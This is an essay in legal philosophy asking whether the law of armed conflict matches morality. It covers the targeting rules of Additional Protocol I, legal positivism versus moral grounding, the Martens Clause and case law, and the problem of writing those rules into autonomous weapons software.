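# Do the Law of Armed Conflict and Ethics Coincide? Legal Positivism, Moral Grounding and Targeting Rules in Software

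## The question and the rules it concerns

The law of armed conflict, which lawyers also call international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and customs that governs how states and armed groups fight. Its rules settle whom soldiers may attack, how much harm to civilians they may risk, and how they must treat enemies who can no longer fight. People argued about right and wrong in war for many centuries before anyone wrote such rules down, and the moral and legal arguments have never fully separated. The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Laws of War* that classical writers on just war presented their moral conclusions as natural law, which no one had enacted or could repeal.

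Suppose an army invades a neighbouring country to annex a province, and one of its platoons attacks a trench. The soldiers in the trench wear uniforms and carry rifles. None has surrendered, and no civilians are nearby. The platoon kills eleven of them, stops firing when the others put up their hands, and bandages the wounded. If none of the attackers has broken a rule on the conduct of war, have they still done something morally wrong?

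The dead men were defending their country against people who had no right to be there, and outside war such a killing would be murder. Yet the attackers followed every rule their instructors taught them, and if the defending army later captures them, it is not allowed to try them for those eleven deaths. "Did they do wrong?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions.

### Three questions

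What makes something a rule of the law of armed conflict is a question about law alone. Legal positivists, the best known of whom are H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, hold that what the law is depends on social facts such as treaties and practice, not on its moral merit. Believers in moral grounding hold that moral principles help determine what the law is. They can cite the Martens Clause, an 1899 treaty clause that keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience in cases the treaty does not cover.

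The question is whether the law permits the same acts that morality permits. It takes the content of the legal rules as known and compares them with a standard outside the law. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2017) asks how soldiers ought to fight. He means the moral "ought", which admits no exceptions, rather than what is required by law or by a force's rules of engagement (the orders on when its own troops may fire). The law plainly permitted the attack on the trench, but that doesn't settle whether the attack was morally permissible.

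Soldiers and the officers who give them orders face the question of whether obeying the law is enough to act rightly. They may have no view on what makes a rule law, and no time to compare the whole code with morality. They want to know whether they need to consider anything else once they have checked the rules.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A positivist can hold that the ban on killing prisoners is law only because states adopted it, and also that it is exactly what morality demands. Another positivist can think that the permission to kill defenders in a trench is morally indefensible but still the law. Someone who believes in moral grounding can argue that "humanity" in a treaty is a moral notion that shapes what the treaty requires, and still object morally to a particular rule, such as the one that allows soldiers to shoot a retreating enemy who has not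 surrendered.

The two questions are connected in one way. If the law permitted nothing that morality forbids, a soldier who followed the law would do nothing morally forbidden. But if law and morality differ, the soldier's question remains open, because the answer depends on how they differ. The law might differ only by being stricter, in which case following it would seldom lead anyone to do wrong. Or it might permit some wrongs and still be a better guide than a frightened person's own judgment under fire.

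### The rules of attack

The fullest written statement of the targeting rules is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, publishes the text in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

Article 48, the basic rule of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".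 A bridge that carried an army to the front last week contributed by its use, but if the front has since moved and nobody needs the bridge, destroying it may offer no definite military advantage, in which case it is no longer a military objective.

A tank remains a military objective by nature, but other objects can change status within hours. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a contribution to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. An attacker who strikes the bus after the soldiers have stopped using it hits a civilian object.

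People can change status too. Under Article 51(3), civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If there is doubt about a house, school, place of worship or other object that normally serves civilian purposes, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. Neither Article 50(1) nor Article 52(3) specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption.

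Distinction prohibits soldiers from aiming at civilians, but it does not protect a family living beside an ammunition depot from the effects of an attack on the depot. Proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), covers that harm. An attack is unlawful if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares expected harm with expected advantage, so the outcome does not decide whether an attacker has broken it. A commander who reasonably expects two civilian deaths has not broken the rule merely because the attack causes twenty, and one who expects twenty for a trivial gain has broken it even if everybody survives.

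The Protocol gives no figure for how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given military advantage. "Excessive" is an evaluative term, meaning that applying it requires a value judgment, and people disagree about what kind of judgment that is. Only harm to civilians counts under the rule. If the platoon had killed eleven hundred soldiers in the trench instead of eleven, proportionality in this sense would still not have applied.

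Article 57 adds precautions, most of them addressed to the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics to avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as they can. Attackers must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. An attack can therefore pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful because the planners skipped a check they could have made.

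Combatants are also protected once they are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unconscious or unable to fight back because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It covers people whom the attacker recognises as out of the fight and those whom he should have recognised, so a soldier who shoots without looking is not excused because he failed to see that someone was surrendering.

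Finally, Article 43(2) gives members of the armed forces, other than medical personnel and chaplains, "the right to participate directly in hostilities". An enemy who captures the platoon may hold its soldiers as prisoners of war and prosecute them for war crimes, but because of this right may not try them for murder or otherwise punish them for having fought.

### Treaty, custom and who is bound

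A treaty binds the states that have consented to it. Practically every state, 196 in all, is party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Protocol I has 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and India and Israel are not parties either. The ICRC has told the United Nations that several of the states outside the Additional Protocols were then involved in armed conflicts, and that their absence leaves doubt about which rules everyone shares.

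Custom fills much of the gap. A customary rule exists where states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they signed anything. Lawyers widely accept that distinction and proportionality bind as custom, so a state outside the Protocol must still follow them, although the exact wording of an article may not bind it. Custom also makes it hard to avoid the question of what makes a rule law. A treaty has a text, a date and a list of signatures, but to state a customary rule, somebody has to decide which acts count as practice, which official statements show a sense of legal duty, and what to do with states that praise a rule and break it. A positivist treats this as difficult fact-finding, while a believer in moral grounding suspects that these decisions already involve moral judgment.

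### Going to war and fighting it

None of the rules above depends on who started the war. International law separates the rules on resorting to war, *jus ad bellum*, from the rules on how war is fought, *jus in bello*. The law of armed conflict, including all the targeting rules, belongs to *jus in bello*.

The balance between the two has shifted a good deal. Medieval doctrine set conditions for going to war, above all a just cause. According to McMahan, those conditions lost their force as states grew stronger, and by the nineteenth century a state could lawfully go to war as a matter of policy. Amos Hershey wrote in 1906 that from a purely legal standpoint wars were "neither just nor unjust". Two world wars ended that freedom, and under the United Nations Charter a state may use force against another only with Security Council authorisation or in individual or collective self-defence against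 an armed attack.

An invasion to annex a province meets neither condition, so the state that ordered it has broken the law on resorting to war. Its soldiers nevertheless have the same rights and duties in combat as the soldiers they fight. This principle, the legal equality of combatants, is explicit in the preamble to the Protocol. The drafting states declared there that nothing in the text legitimises aggression. They also reaffirmed that the protections of the Protocol and the Geneva Conventions apply to everyone they cover, regardless of the origin of the conflict or "the causes espoused by or attributed to the Parties". Lazar reads that passage together with Article 43 as the clearest legal statement of the principle.

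The legal rule resembles the moral equality of combatants, the thesis that soldiers on both sides have an equal moral permission to kill each other. Philosophers who discuss it call soldiers "just combatants" if their side has a just cause and "unjust combatants" if it does not. The treaty establishes that the law treats both alike. McMahan gives the example of a young Pole who enlisted to resist the Nazi invasion and was shot by a German soldier in open battle. The treaty cannot settle whether the Pole suffered a moral wrong. McMahan thinks such killings were wrong even where they broke no rule of *jus in bello*.

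### When someone has to write the rule down

For most of its history this argument had little effect on how anyone drafted an order, but autonomous weapons have changed that. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines these systems by what triggers the strike. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or a radar return, and it fires when the readings fit a target profile, which is a general description of a kind of target, such as the shape, infrared signature, or speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

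A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, and so do the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, when they run in automatic mode. A drone that only navigates by itself does not meet it, and neither does software that recommends targets to an officer. Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and usually with an operator who watches and can stop them.

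The user of such a weapon does not choose its specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike. The legal judgment that a soldier makes at the moment of firing therefore has to come earlier and cover every strike the weapon might make while it is active. The soldier at the trench can stop when he sees a man drop his rifle and raise his arms, without needing a definition of surrender. A programmer must specify which sensor readings count as surrender, how much doubt makes a figure a civilian, and how the weapon is to treat the bus after the troops have got off. The programmer must also set a threshold for "excessive" or leave that decision to a person. If state practice has fixed what the word means, the programmer can in principle look it up, but if applying it takes moral judgment, the programmer has to make that judgment in advance, for strangers, or leave it out of the machine.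 And if a lawful attack can still be wrong, a weapon that complies perfectly with the law will carry out wrongful attacks too, with nobody at the trench who might have held fire. The ICRC holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgment about the particular context, and that states must deal with the ethical concerns as well as meet the legal requirements.

States have not yet agreed on new treaty rules for these weapons. ABC News's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that United Nations talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to limits. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, people who write targeting software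 have to work from the existing law. Diplomats drafted the fullest text of that law in the 1970s for human readers.

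## The view that the law is only what states have made

Legal positivists treat what the law is as a question of fact, separate from whether the law is any good. As the English jurist John Austin put it, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, 2003).

Green (2009), in *Legal Positivism*, points out that a legal positivist can believe in a universal, objective morality, because positivism is a thesis about how laws relate to facts and merits and leaves the nature of morality open. It is therefore a mistake to equate positivism with moral scepticism, as people sometimes do.

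### Impunity and conscience

Writers on war distinguished what is lawful from what is moral long before anyone called himself a positivist. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius identifies two senses of "permissible". An act may be permissible because it is free from moral wrong, even if a better person would do something else, or merely because nobody will punish it, as with theft in Sparta. When he writes that the law of nations permits soldiers to harm an enemy, he means only that they may do so with impunity, and this applies to both sides, whichever has the just cause.

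The impunity Grotius described covered the killing of anyone in enemy territory, including women and infants, and of captives, hostages and people trying to surrender. He established each item largely by collecting cases from Thucydides, Livy, Tacitus and others, which is roughly how a modern lawyer looks for state practice. He explained that nations had accepted such a rule because outsiders who ruled on which side was just would be drawn into the war, and because even in a lawful war nobody can reliably tell from outward signs how much force self-defence justifies.

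His treatment of poison shows most clearly that he thought people had made this law. He argued that under the law of nature, if you may kill a man, it doesn't matter whether you use a sword or poison. But the nations "of the better sort" had banned poison. He suspected that kings began the ban, since arms protect a king better than other men but do little against poison. So a rule could be law even if it began in self-interest and forbade what natural law allows.

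Six chapters later he says he must take back from belligerents "nearly all the privileges which I seemed to grant". Every act of an unjust war is morally unjust, even if the ruler declared the war properly, and those who knowingly took part must compensate for the damage. Even in a just war, soldiers may kill intentionally only as a just punishment or when they have no other way to protect life and property. On this account the platoon that attacked the trench has impunity for the eleven deaths, but its members owe amends if they knew their cause was unjust.

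The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel developed the contrast into a system in *The Law of Nations* (1758). The necessary law of nations is the law of nature applied to states. It cannot change and binds the conscience. The voluntary law, which rests on states' presumed consent, governs what they may demand of one another. Vattel grouped the voluntary law with treaties (express consent) and custom (tacit consent) as the positive law of nations.

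Vattel says that under the necessary law, whoever fights without a lawful cause has no rights, and each of his hostile acts is an injustice. But states have no common judge, and if each side could treat the other's soldiers as robbers, the war would grow bloodier and harder to end, neutrals would join it, and no one could be sure of owning anything captured in it. He therefore concludes that, for outward purposes, regular war has to count as just on both sides, under rules that are "sure and easy in the application". This gives an aggressor only impunity. Vattel compares him to a debtor who refuses to pay because the time limit for suing has run out. The courts will not make the debtor pay, but he has still done wrong. Vattel disagrees with Grotius about the troops. He argues that soldiers must presume their sovereign's orders are just unless the injustice is beyond dispute, so the guilt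 and the duty to repair the damage belong to the sovereign alone.

Neither man was a positivist in the modern sense. Vattel thought that an unjust custom is not binding, and that where states have not consented to the voluntary law, natural law supplies their consent. A positivist rejects both claims but keeps the outward law, which must then be based on some actual human practice.

McMahan traces that change partly to Thomas Hobbes's ideas that law can be a product of agreement with no natural model and that a sovereign with no superior faces no moral limits. By the time Amos Hershey wrote that wars were legally neither just nor unjust, lawyers were treating war as a fact, like a death or a shipwreck, to which the law attached rights and duties for belligerents and neutrals. That doctrine differs from positivism, though the two are easily confused, because it described what the law contained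 in 1906. States have since changed that content through the United Nations Charter, and a positivist can readily say that the resort to war is now subject to legal judgment because states made it so.

### Hart on law without a legislature

H. L. A. Hart gave positivism its standard modern form in a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, and a book, *The Concept of Law* (1961). His separation thesis holds that law and morality have no necessary connection. He accepted that moral opinion shapes legislation and that legal systems share some content with morality. But he denied that a rule fails to be law merely because it is immoral, or becomes law merely because it would be a good one. In a developed legal system, a rule counts as law if it passes the tests that officials use to identify law. Hart called this set of tests the rule of recognition, and he held that it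 exists only because officials follow it.

International law seemed to fit this view poorly because it had no legislature, no courts that could compel states to appear, and no central enforcement. Austin, who thought of law as a sovereign's commands backed by threats, had classed it as a kind of morality. Hart rejects that classification. He argues that a rule can bind without an organised threat behind it, as long as people treat it as a standard, press each other to follow it and criticise those who don't. Governments also cite treaties, precedents and jurists rather than arguing as moralists would. Many of their rules are morally indifferent, and they can change a rule from a chosen date, which they could not do with a moral duty such as the duty not to bomb villages. Protocol I, for example, binds a state six months after the state ratifies it.

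Hart conceded that international law had no rule of recognition. He thought its rules formed a set rather than a system, and that each counted as law simply because states accept it. He also rejected the theory that a state is bound only by what it has agreed to. A newly independent state comes under the general rules at once, without being asked for its consent. And agreements can bind only if some rule already makes them binding, and that rule can't itself rest on an agreement. "What states have made" must therefore include shared practice as well as signed treaties, which is how a positivist can say that distinction binds states that haven't joined the Protocol.

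### Raz's argument from authority

Joseph Raz went further than Hart and argued that morality can never be among the tests for what the law is. His sources thesis holds that all law is source-based, meaning that "its existence and content can be determined by reference to social facts alone", as *Raz and Argument from Authority (Part One)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2013) puts it. Raz argued for this thesis in his article *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985) by analysing what an authority is for.

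Suppose two armies cannot agree where a ceasefire line should run. One side cares about a river crossing and the other about three villages, and they ask a neutral officer to decide. She weighs their reasons and announces that the line follows the east bank. A commander who then had to work out where the fairest line would run, in order to know what she had decided, would have gained nothing by asking her. The general argument goes like this:

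1. Officials in every legal system claim authority for its rules. They present the rules as binding, not as advice.
2. The claim may be false, but law must at least be the kind of thing that could have authority.
3. An authority's directives are meant to replace the subjects' own judgment about what to do. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, calls this the pre-emption thesis.
4. A directive can do that only under two conditions, which the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports (2010), sets out. It must express someone's view of what ought to be done, and its subjects must be able to understand it without going back to the reasons it was supposed to settle.
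5. If people had to reason morally about those same reasons to discover what the law requires, the law would fail the latter condition.
6. So people must be able to identify the law from social facts alone.

The argument's conclusion is about how people find out what the law is, and it does not depend on the law being good. It requires only that a rule could deserve obedience. Raz had a separate test for whether a rule actually does.

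Custom is a problem for step 4. A treaty expresses the view of the states that adopted it, but no one deliberately made the customary rule of distinction. A follower of Raz can answer that states which act from a sense of legal duty share a view about what armies ought to do, and that this shared view is enough. That seems right for the core of a rule that nearly everyone professes, but it is much less convincing at the edges, where states agree on the words and mean different things by them.

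### What nobody has prohibited

On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, and argued that Turkey had to point to a rule authorising the prosecution.

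The judges instead required France to show a rule forbidding the prosecution. In its 1927 judgment, the court explained that the rules binding states come from their own free will, as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usage. It concluded, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." The court found no such prohibition, and Turkey won on the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. States later reversed this particular result by treaty, so that today only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after a collision at sea.

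The decision's general idea has lasted longer than its result. Lawyers call it the Lotus principle: international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. In war, this means that anyone who objects to a state's new weapon has to find a rule that the weapon or its use would break, while the state does not need to find a clause that allows it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 do provide that the right to choose means of injuring the enemy is not unlimited, but a positivist reads this as another rule that states adopted, with its force depending on the particular limits they have accepted. The usual reply to the Lotus principle is the Martens Clause, which believers in moral grounding strongly emphasize.

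Positivism doesn't strictly require the principle, although people often treat the two as the same. If no treaty or practice covers some conduct, the conduct breaks no rule, but that doesn't mean states have granted anyone a right to it or that others must put up with it. Captured combatants escape trial for fighting because Article 43(2) expressly gives them a right to fight, and the absence of a rule gives nobody that protection. Anyone who thinks that the absence of a rule amounts to a right needs a further rule to that effect, and has to show that states accept that rule too.

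### What enemies can agree on

The case for positivism is stronger in war than almost anywhere else. An army that invades to annex a province may believe, or its government may at least maintain, that the province was always its own, while the defenders think they are fighting thieves. If either side had to settle who owned the province before knowing how to treat a prisoner, no prisoner would be safe. Both sides can read the same convention and find the same duties in it, and so can a neutral, a court or the ICRC. Vattel argued for easily applied rules on the same grounds, but he also relied on the presumed consent of states, which this argument leaves out.

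Separating law from merit also makes it possible to condemn a rule while accepting that it is law. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg did this in 1948, in the trial of Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other German commanders. Von Leeb's troops had besieged Leningrad, and one charge concerned an order to fire artillery at civilians who tried to leave, to drive them back into the starving city. The judges found that existing law allowed a besieger to do this and held that the order was not criminal. They wrote that they "might wish the law were otherwise" but had to administer it as they found it. In 1977 the states that drafted Protocol I prohibited the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare.

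One can read that judgment as a disgrace, or as a clearer guide for the drafters to what needed changing than any strained acquittal or conviction would have been. Hart would have allowed both readings, since calling a rule law does not excuse anyone for having used it.

### Wicked law

The German philosopher Gustav Radbruch, a former minister of justice, disagreed. He argued in 1946 that the positivist belief that "law is law" had left German lawyers defenceless against statutes that were themselves criminal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, natural lawyers hold that a norm cannot become law unless it passes some moral threshold. Radbruch set that threshold low, arguing that courts should normally apply even an unjust statute for the sake of certainty. But he thought a statute must give way to justice when its injustice becomes intolerable, and that when lawmakers never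 aimed at justice and deliberately denied that people are equal, the result is not law at all.

The Nuremberg trials seem to support him. Many defendants had acted under orders that were valid by their own state's standards, and they objected that the victors were punishing them under rules made afterwards. Must a positivist accept that objection?

A legal positivist can hold that most war crimes are illegal without requiring law to meet a moral threshold, because a rule can be valid in one legal system and require a crime under another. In October 1942, for example, Hitler secretly ordered German troops to kill captured commandos, even those who tried to surrender. The order may have been valid in the German system, but the Hague Regulations and the Geneva Convention of 1929, which Germany had accepted, forbade it.

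The charge of waging aggressive war is harder. Germany had signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy but did not mention punishing individuals. The judges of the International Military Tribunal answered that the maxim against retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that it would be more unjust to let knowing aggressors go free. Hans Kelsen, the leading positivist in international law at the time, largely accepted that reasoning. He thought two demands of justice conflicted and that punishing those responsible was more important. A positivist can therefore endorse the verdict, but must admit that part of the law was new.

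Hart made the same argument in his 1958 essay, about a much smaller case. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler while he was home on leave. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. After the war she was tried for unlawfully depriving him of his freedom, and pleaded that her conduct had been lawful at the time. Hart believed that the appeal court had convicted her by declaring the Nazi statute void. (He later acknowledged that the report he relied on had misdescribed the judgment, so the case is best treated as hypothetical.) He thought it would have been more honest to pass a retroactive law and admit that punishing her meant sacrificing one moral principle to another. Declaring that the statute had never been law hides that choice. In his view, the German lawyers' error was to believe that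 if something is law, people must obey it. Jeremy Bentham and Austin, who insisted on separating law and morals, spent much of their energy attacking the laws of their day.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. He thought Hart had conceded too much to the Nazis by calling what they produced law. They had kept some statutes secret, legalised murders after the fact, and ignored their own rules when it suited them. Fuller held that lawmaking has standards built into it. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably stable, and officials must apply the rules they announce. He called these standards law's internal morality, and argued that a regime that flouts them badly enough has no legal system. Hart answered that they are principles of efficiency, which a poisoner has too, so a careful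 tyrant could satisfy every one.

The siege of Leningrad suggests that Hart was right that an unjust rule can still be law. The rule that let a besieger drive fleeing civilians back was general, public and clear enough for the judges to apply, and Fuller's standards give no ground for denying that it was law. Radbruch's formula might, but somebody would have to decide which injustices are intolerable, and in a war each side would start with the other's. Radbruch wrote for the courts of a single defeated country, where shared judges could decide this, but two armies in the field have no such judges.

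### When the treaty itself uses moral words

The last difficulty comes from the legal sources themselves. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to treat prisoners of war humanely at all times. Suppose a camp keeps the lights on in every cell day and night for weeks. Suppose also that this is inhumane, but that no treaty mentions it, no court has ruled on it, and armies disagree about it. Has the commandant broken the law?

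An inclusive positivist can say that the lights were unlawful from the first night, before anyone ruled on them, because states put a moral test into the treaty and the lights fail it. This is still positivism, since the test has legal force only because states chose to adopt it. If they had instead adopted a closed list of forbidden treatments, the moral wrongness of the lights would have had no legal effect. Waluchow (2001), in *Legal positivism, inclusive versus exclusive*, defines inclusive positivism as the view that it is "conceptually possible, but not necessary" that a norm's validity depends on its consistency with moral principles. Hart came to agree. According to Leiter Reports, he treated it as a contingent fact about some systems, such as the Anglo-American ones, that officials sometimes use moral criteria to decide what is law.

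Exclusive positivists hold that a rule's validity can never depend on its moral merit, and Raz's sources thesis extends this to the rule's content. On his view, the sources establish that captors must apply a standard of humaneness and that a court hearing the case must reason morally, but not that the lights are inhumane. A court that concludes they are inhumane is using moral discretion, as the law directs, and its ruling adds to the law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* connects this with the wider positivist view that judges make new law when a case does not fall clearly under a rule. Raz compared this to an English court applying French law to a contract signed in Paris. The court has a duty to consult French law, but that does not make French law part of English law.

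In many cases the disagreement makes no difference. If states and courts have long understood humane treatment to include food, medical care and protection from violence, then those requirements are law on either view, because a researcher can find them in the record. The two camps disagree only about questions the record does not settle. If a court gets the moral answer to such a question wrong, an inclusive positivist thinks it has misstated the law, while an exclusive positivist thinks it has made bad law. Until a court rules, the exclusive positivist can say only that the commandant did something morally wrong, on a matter the law required him to judge morally, and that no legal rule had yet settled that the lights were forbidden.

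The main reason to accept this view is Raz's argument from authority. If the commandant must work out for himself what humaneness requires, the treaty has not replaced his judgment on that point with anyone else's. Inclusive positivists reply that the moral reasons used to test a rule's validity need not be the ones the rule was meant to settle. A court might strike down a curfew because it discriminates unfairly, though the people who obey the curfew never need to think about discrimination. This reply works for tests of validity but less well for a word like "humane", because the commandant has to weigh the same reasons that the treaty was supposed to settle for him.

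Exclusive positivists think that a complete record of every treaty, practice, official statement and judgment on the conduct of war would contain all the law there is. Inclusive positivists think there could also be law that no one could find in the record without moral reasoning. Neither thinks the record would contain the answer about the lights. On either theory, a programmer who searched the record for the unsettled meaning of "humane" or "excessive" would not find it. The theories differ only over whether the law also leaves that meaning unsettled.

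## The view that moral principle is part of the law

Believers in moral grounding would tell the programmer to look beyond the record, because they think a lawyer sometimes has to reason about right and wrong to find out what the law already is. As evidence, they most often cite the Martens Clause, a sentence that states themselves adopted.

### A compromise about resistance fighters

In 1899 the delegates to a peace conference at The Hague could not agree about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Crawford (2006) explains in *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* that the large military powers of Europe regarded these people as *francs-tireurs*, irregulars whom an army could execute, while the smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The smaller states expected to be occupied. Belgium's senior delegate, Auguste Beernaert, objected to the two draft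 articles that defined who was a combatant.

Fyodor Martens, a jurist in the Russian delegation, broke the deadlock by reading out a declaration, which the conference put into the preamble of its convention on land warfare. In it, the delegates admitted that they had not managed to regulate every case, but said they did not mean to leave the rest to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders". Until a fuller code existed, inhabitants and belligerents would remain under the protection of principles that result from established usages, "from the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". Beernaert said he could now vote for the articles.

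Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, warns against reading too much idealism into the Clause. The next lines of the preamble tie the declaration especially to the two disputed articles. Historians often describe Martens as a practical diplomat serving imperial Russia, one of the powers that wanted freedom to punish resisters. Resisters could appeal to the Clause, but it gave them no agreed status. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its troops killed more than 5,000 civilians, many of them as supposed *francs-tireurs*.

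States nevertheless kept repeating the Clause. In 1977 the drafters of Protocol I moved it from the preamble to Article 1(2), which places people under principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Protocol II, the companion treaty on civil wars, leaves out custom but keeps the other two, apparently because the drafters thought states had too little practice in regulating civil wars.

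### A reminder, a guide or a source

Lawyers still disagree about what the Clause does. The ICRC left it out of its 2005 study of customary rules, judging it insufficiently developed, as Paulina Rob recounts in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* (2025).

Militarily powerful states have usually read the Martens Clause as a reminder that customary law still binds them where no treaty rule applies. The United Kingdom took this position in the 1990s, when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) reports that the British government accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make the weapons lawful, but insisted that anyone who thought them unlawful had to find a customary rule against them. Russia went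 further and argued that the Clause was obsolete, because it was meant to apply only until there was a complete code, which the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had supplied. Nauru replied that those treaties had repeated the Clause. The English lawyer Christopher Greenwood defended the narrow reading, arguing that "the public conscience" is too vague to support a separate rule of law.

On this reading the words about humanity and conscience are redundant, but the Clause can still be useful as a reminder, contrary to the usual complaint that it is left with no function. In 2002 three Bosnian army officers facing trial for failing to punish their subordinates' crimes argued that commanders had no such responsibility in civil wars, because Protocol I has rules on it and Protocol II has none. Hayashi describes how the trial judges used the Clause to reject this inference from silence, and then found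 the rule in custom.

Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist and judge, treated the Clause as a guide to interpretation, arguing that when a rule is in doubt, lawyers should choose the reading that fits general standards of humanity. He also thought the Clause changed how custom forms in this field. Where humanity is at stake, less state practice would be needed, and more weight would be given to states' belief that the law requires something or that a rule is needed. He presented this as a special rule about custom, so he could remain a positivist.

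Theodor Meron, another jurist who became an international judge, thought that "except in extreme cases" humanity and conscience cannot by themselves make a weapon unlawful. Mauri, in *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects that the Clause is either a binding source or it isn't. This objection seems hasty, because a standard can always be binding and still be too vague to settle most disputes without help, as "excessive" is.

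The boldest reading makes humanity and public conscience sources of law in their own right. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana made the fullest case for it, in a dissent that the ICJ (1996) published with its opinion on nuclear weapons. He gave several reasons:

- The court had accepted that the Clause is itself a rule of customary law. A rule must require something of states, and a mere reminder of other rules does not.
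- People can only "remain" under the protection of principles that already exist, so the drafters cannot have been thinking only of rules that might emerge later.
- "Established custom" would be enough to identify a customary rule. If a principle also had to pass the tests of humanity and conscience, those words would make custom harder to prove, which nobody intended.
- Beernaert changed his vote. Custom would have protected Belgians with or without the declaration, so he must have thought the declaration added something.

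The last of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because a delegate who feared that armies would treat the new treaty as the whole of the law had good reason to want written confirmation that custom still applied. The argument from the wording is better, and Protocol II supports it, since it mentions humanity and conscience without mentioning custom alongside them.

Even if Shahabuddeen was right, that would not refute positivism. Rob observes that on nearly every reading the Clause is a rule about how lawyers should find or interpret other rules, and Hart's theory allows for such rules. An inclusive positivist can say that humanity became a legal test because states agreed to make it one, and Shahabuddeen himself wrote that the source of the principles "lay in the Clause itself". A believer in moral grounding has to show that humanity would have had legal force even without the Clause.

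### Humanity in court

The ICJ seemed to come close to this view in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The Hague convention on notifying ships of minefields applied only in wartime, and Britain and Albania were at peace. The court held that Albania must have known about the mines and had a duty to warn ships. It based this duty on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". Shahabuddeen's ICJ dissent cites this as proof that humanity can have legal force by itself. But the 1949 court, in the same sentence as its appeal to humanity, also relied on freedom of navigation and on each state's duty not to let others use its territory to harm foreign states. It did not say whether humanity alone would have been enough.

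In the nuclear weapons case of 1996, the majority found that using such weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but said they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this, and the president's casting vote decided it, as in the *Lotus* case. The majority called the Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not explain how it works.

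Hayashi notes that the majority identified the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering as binding principles without surveying what states do. The judges cited the Clause and "elementary considerations of humanity" instead, so they appear to have used moral reasoning to determine what the law is. But they called the results principles of customary law, and they could point to the very large number of states that had joined the Hague and Geneva conventions. A positivist can therefore accuse them of giving too little evidence instead.

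Abdul Koroma, a judge from Sierra Leone, would have removed the word "generally". Koroma (1996), *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, argues that the law had no gap, since a single bomb over a large city could kill more than a million people and no use of such a weapon could comply with the existing rules. Ticehurst quotes his complaint that only "an extreme form of positivism" would lead lawyers to look for a specific ban. But his argument needs no moral premise, because it applies accepted rules to the weapon's effects. Its weak point is factual, since some nuclear states had raised the case of a small warhead used against warships on the open sea.

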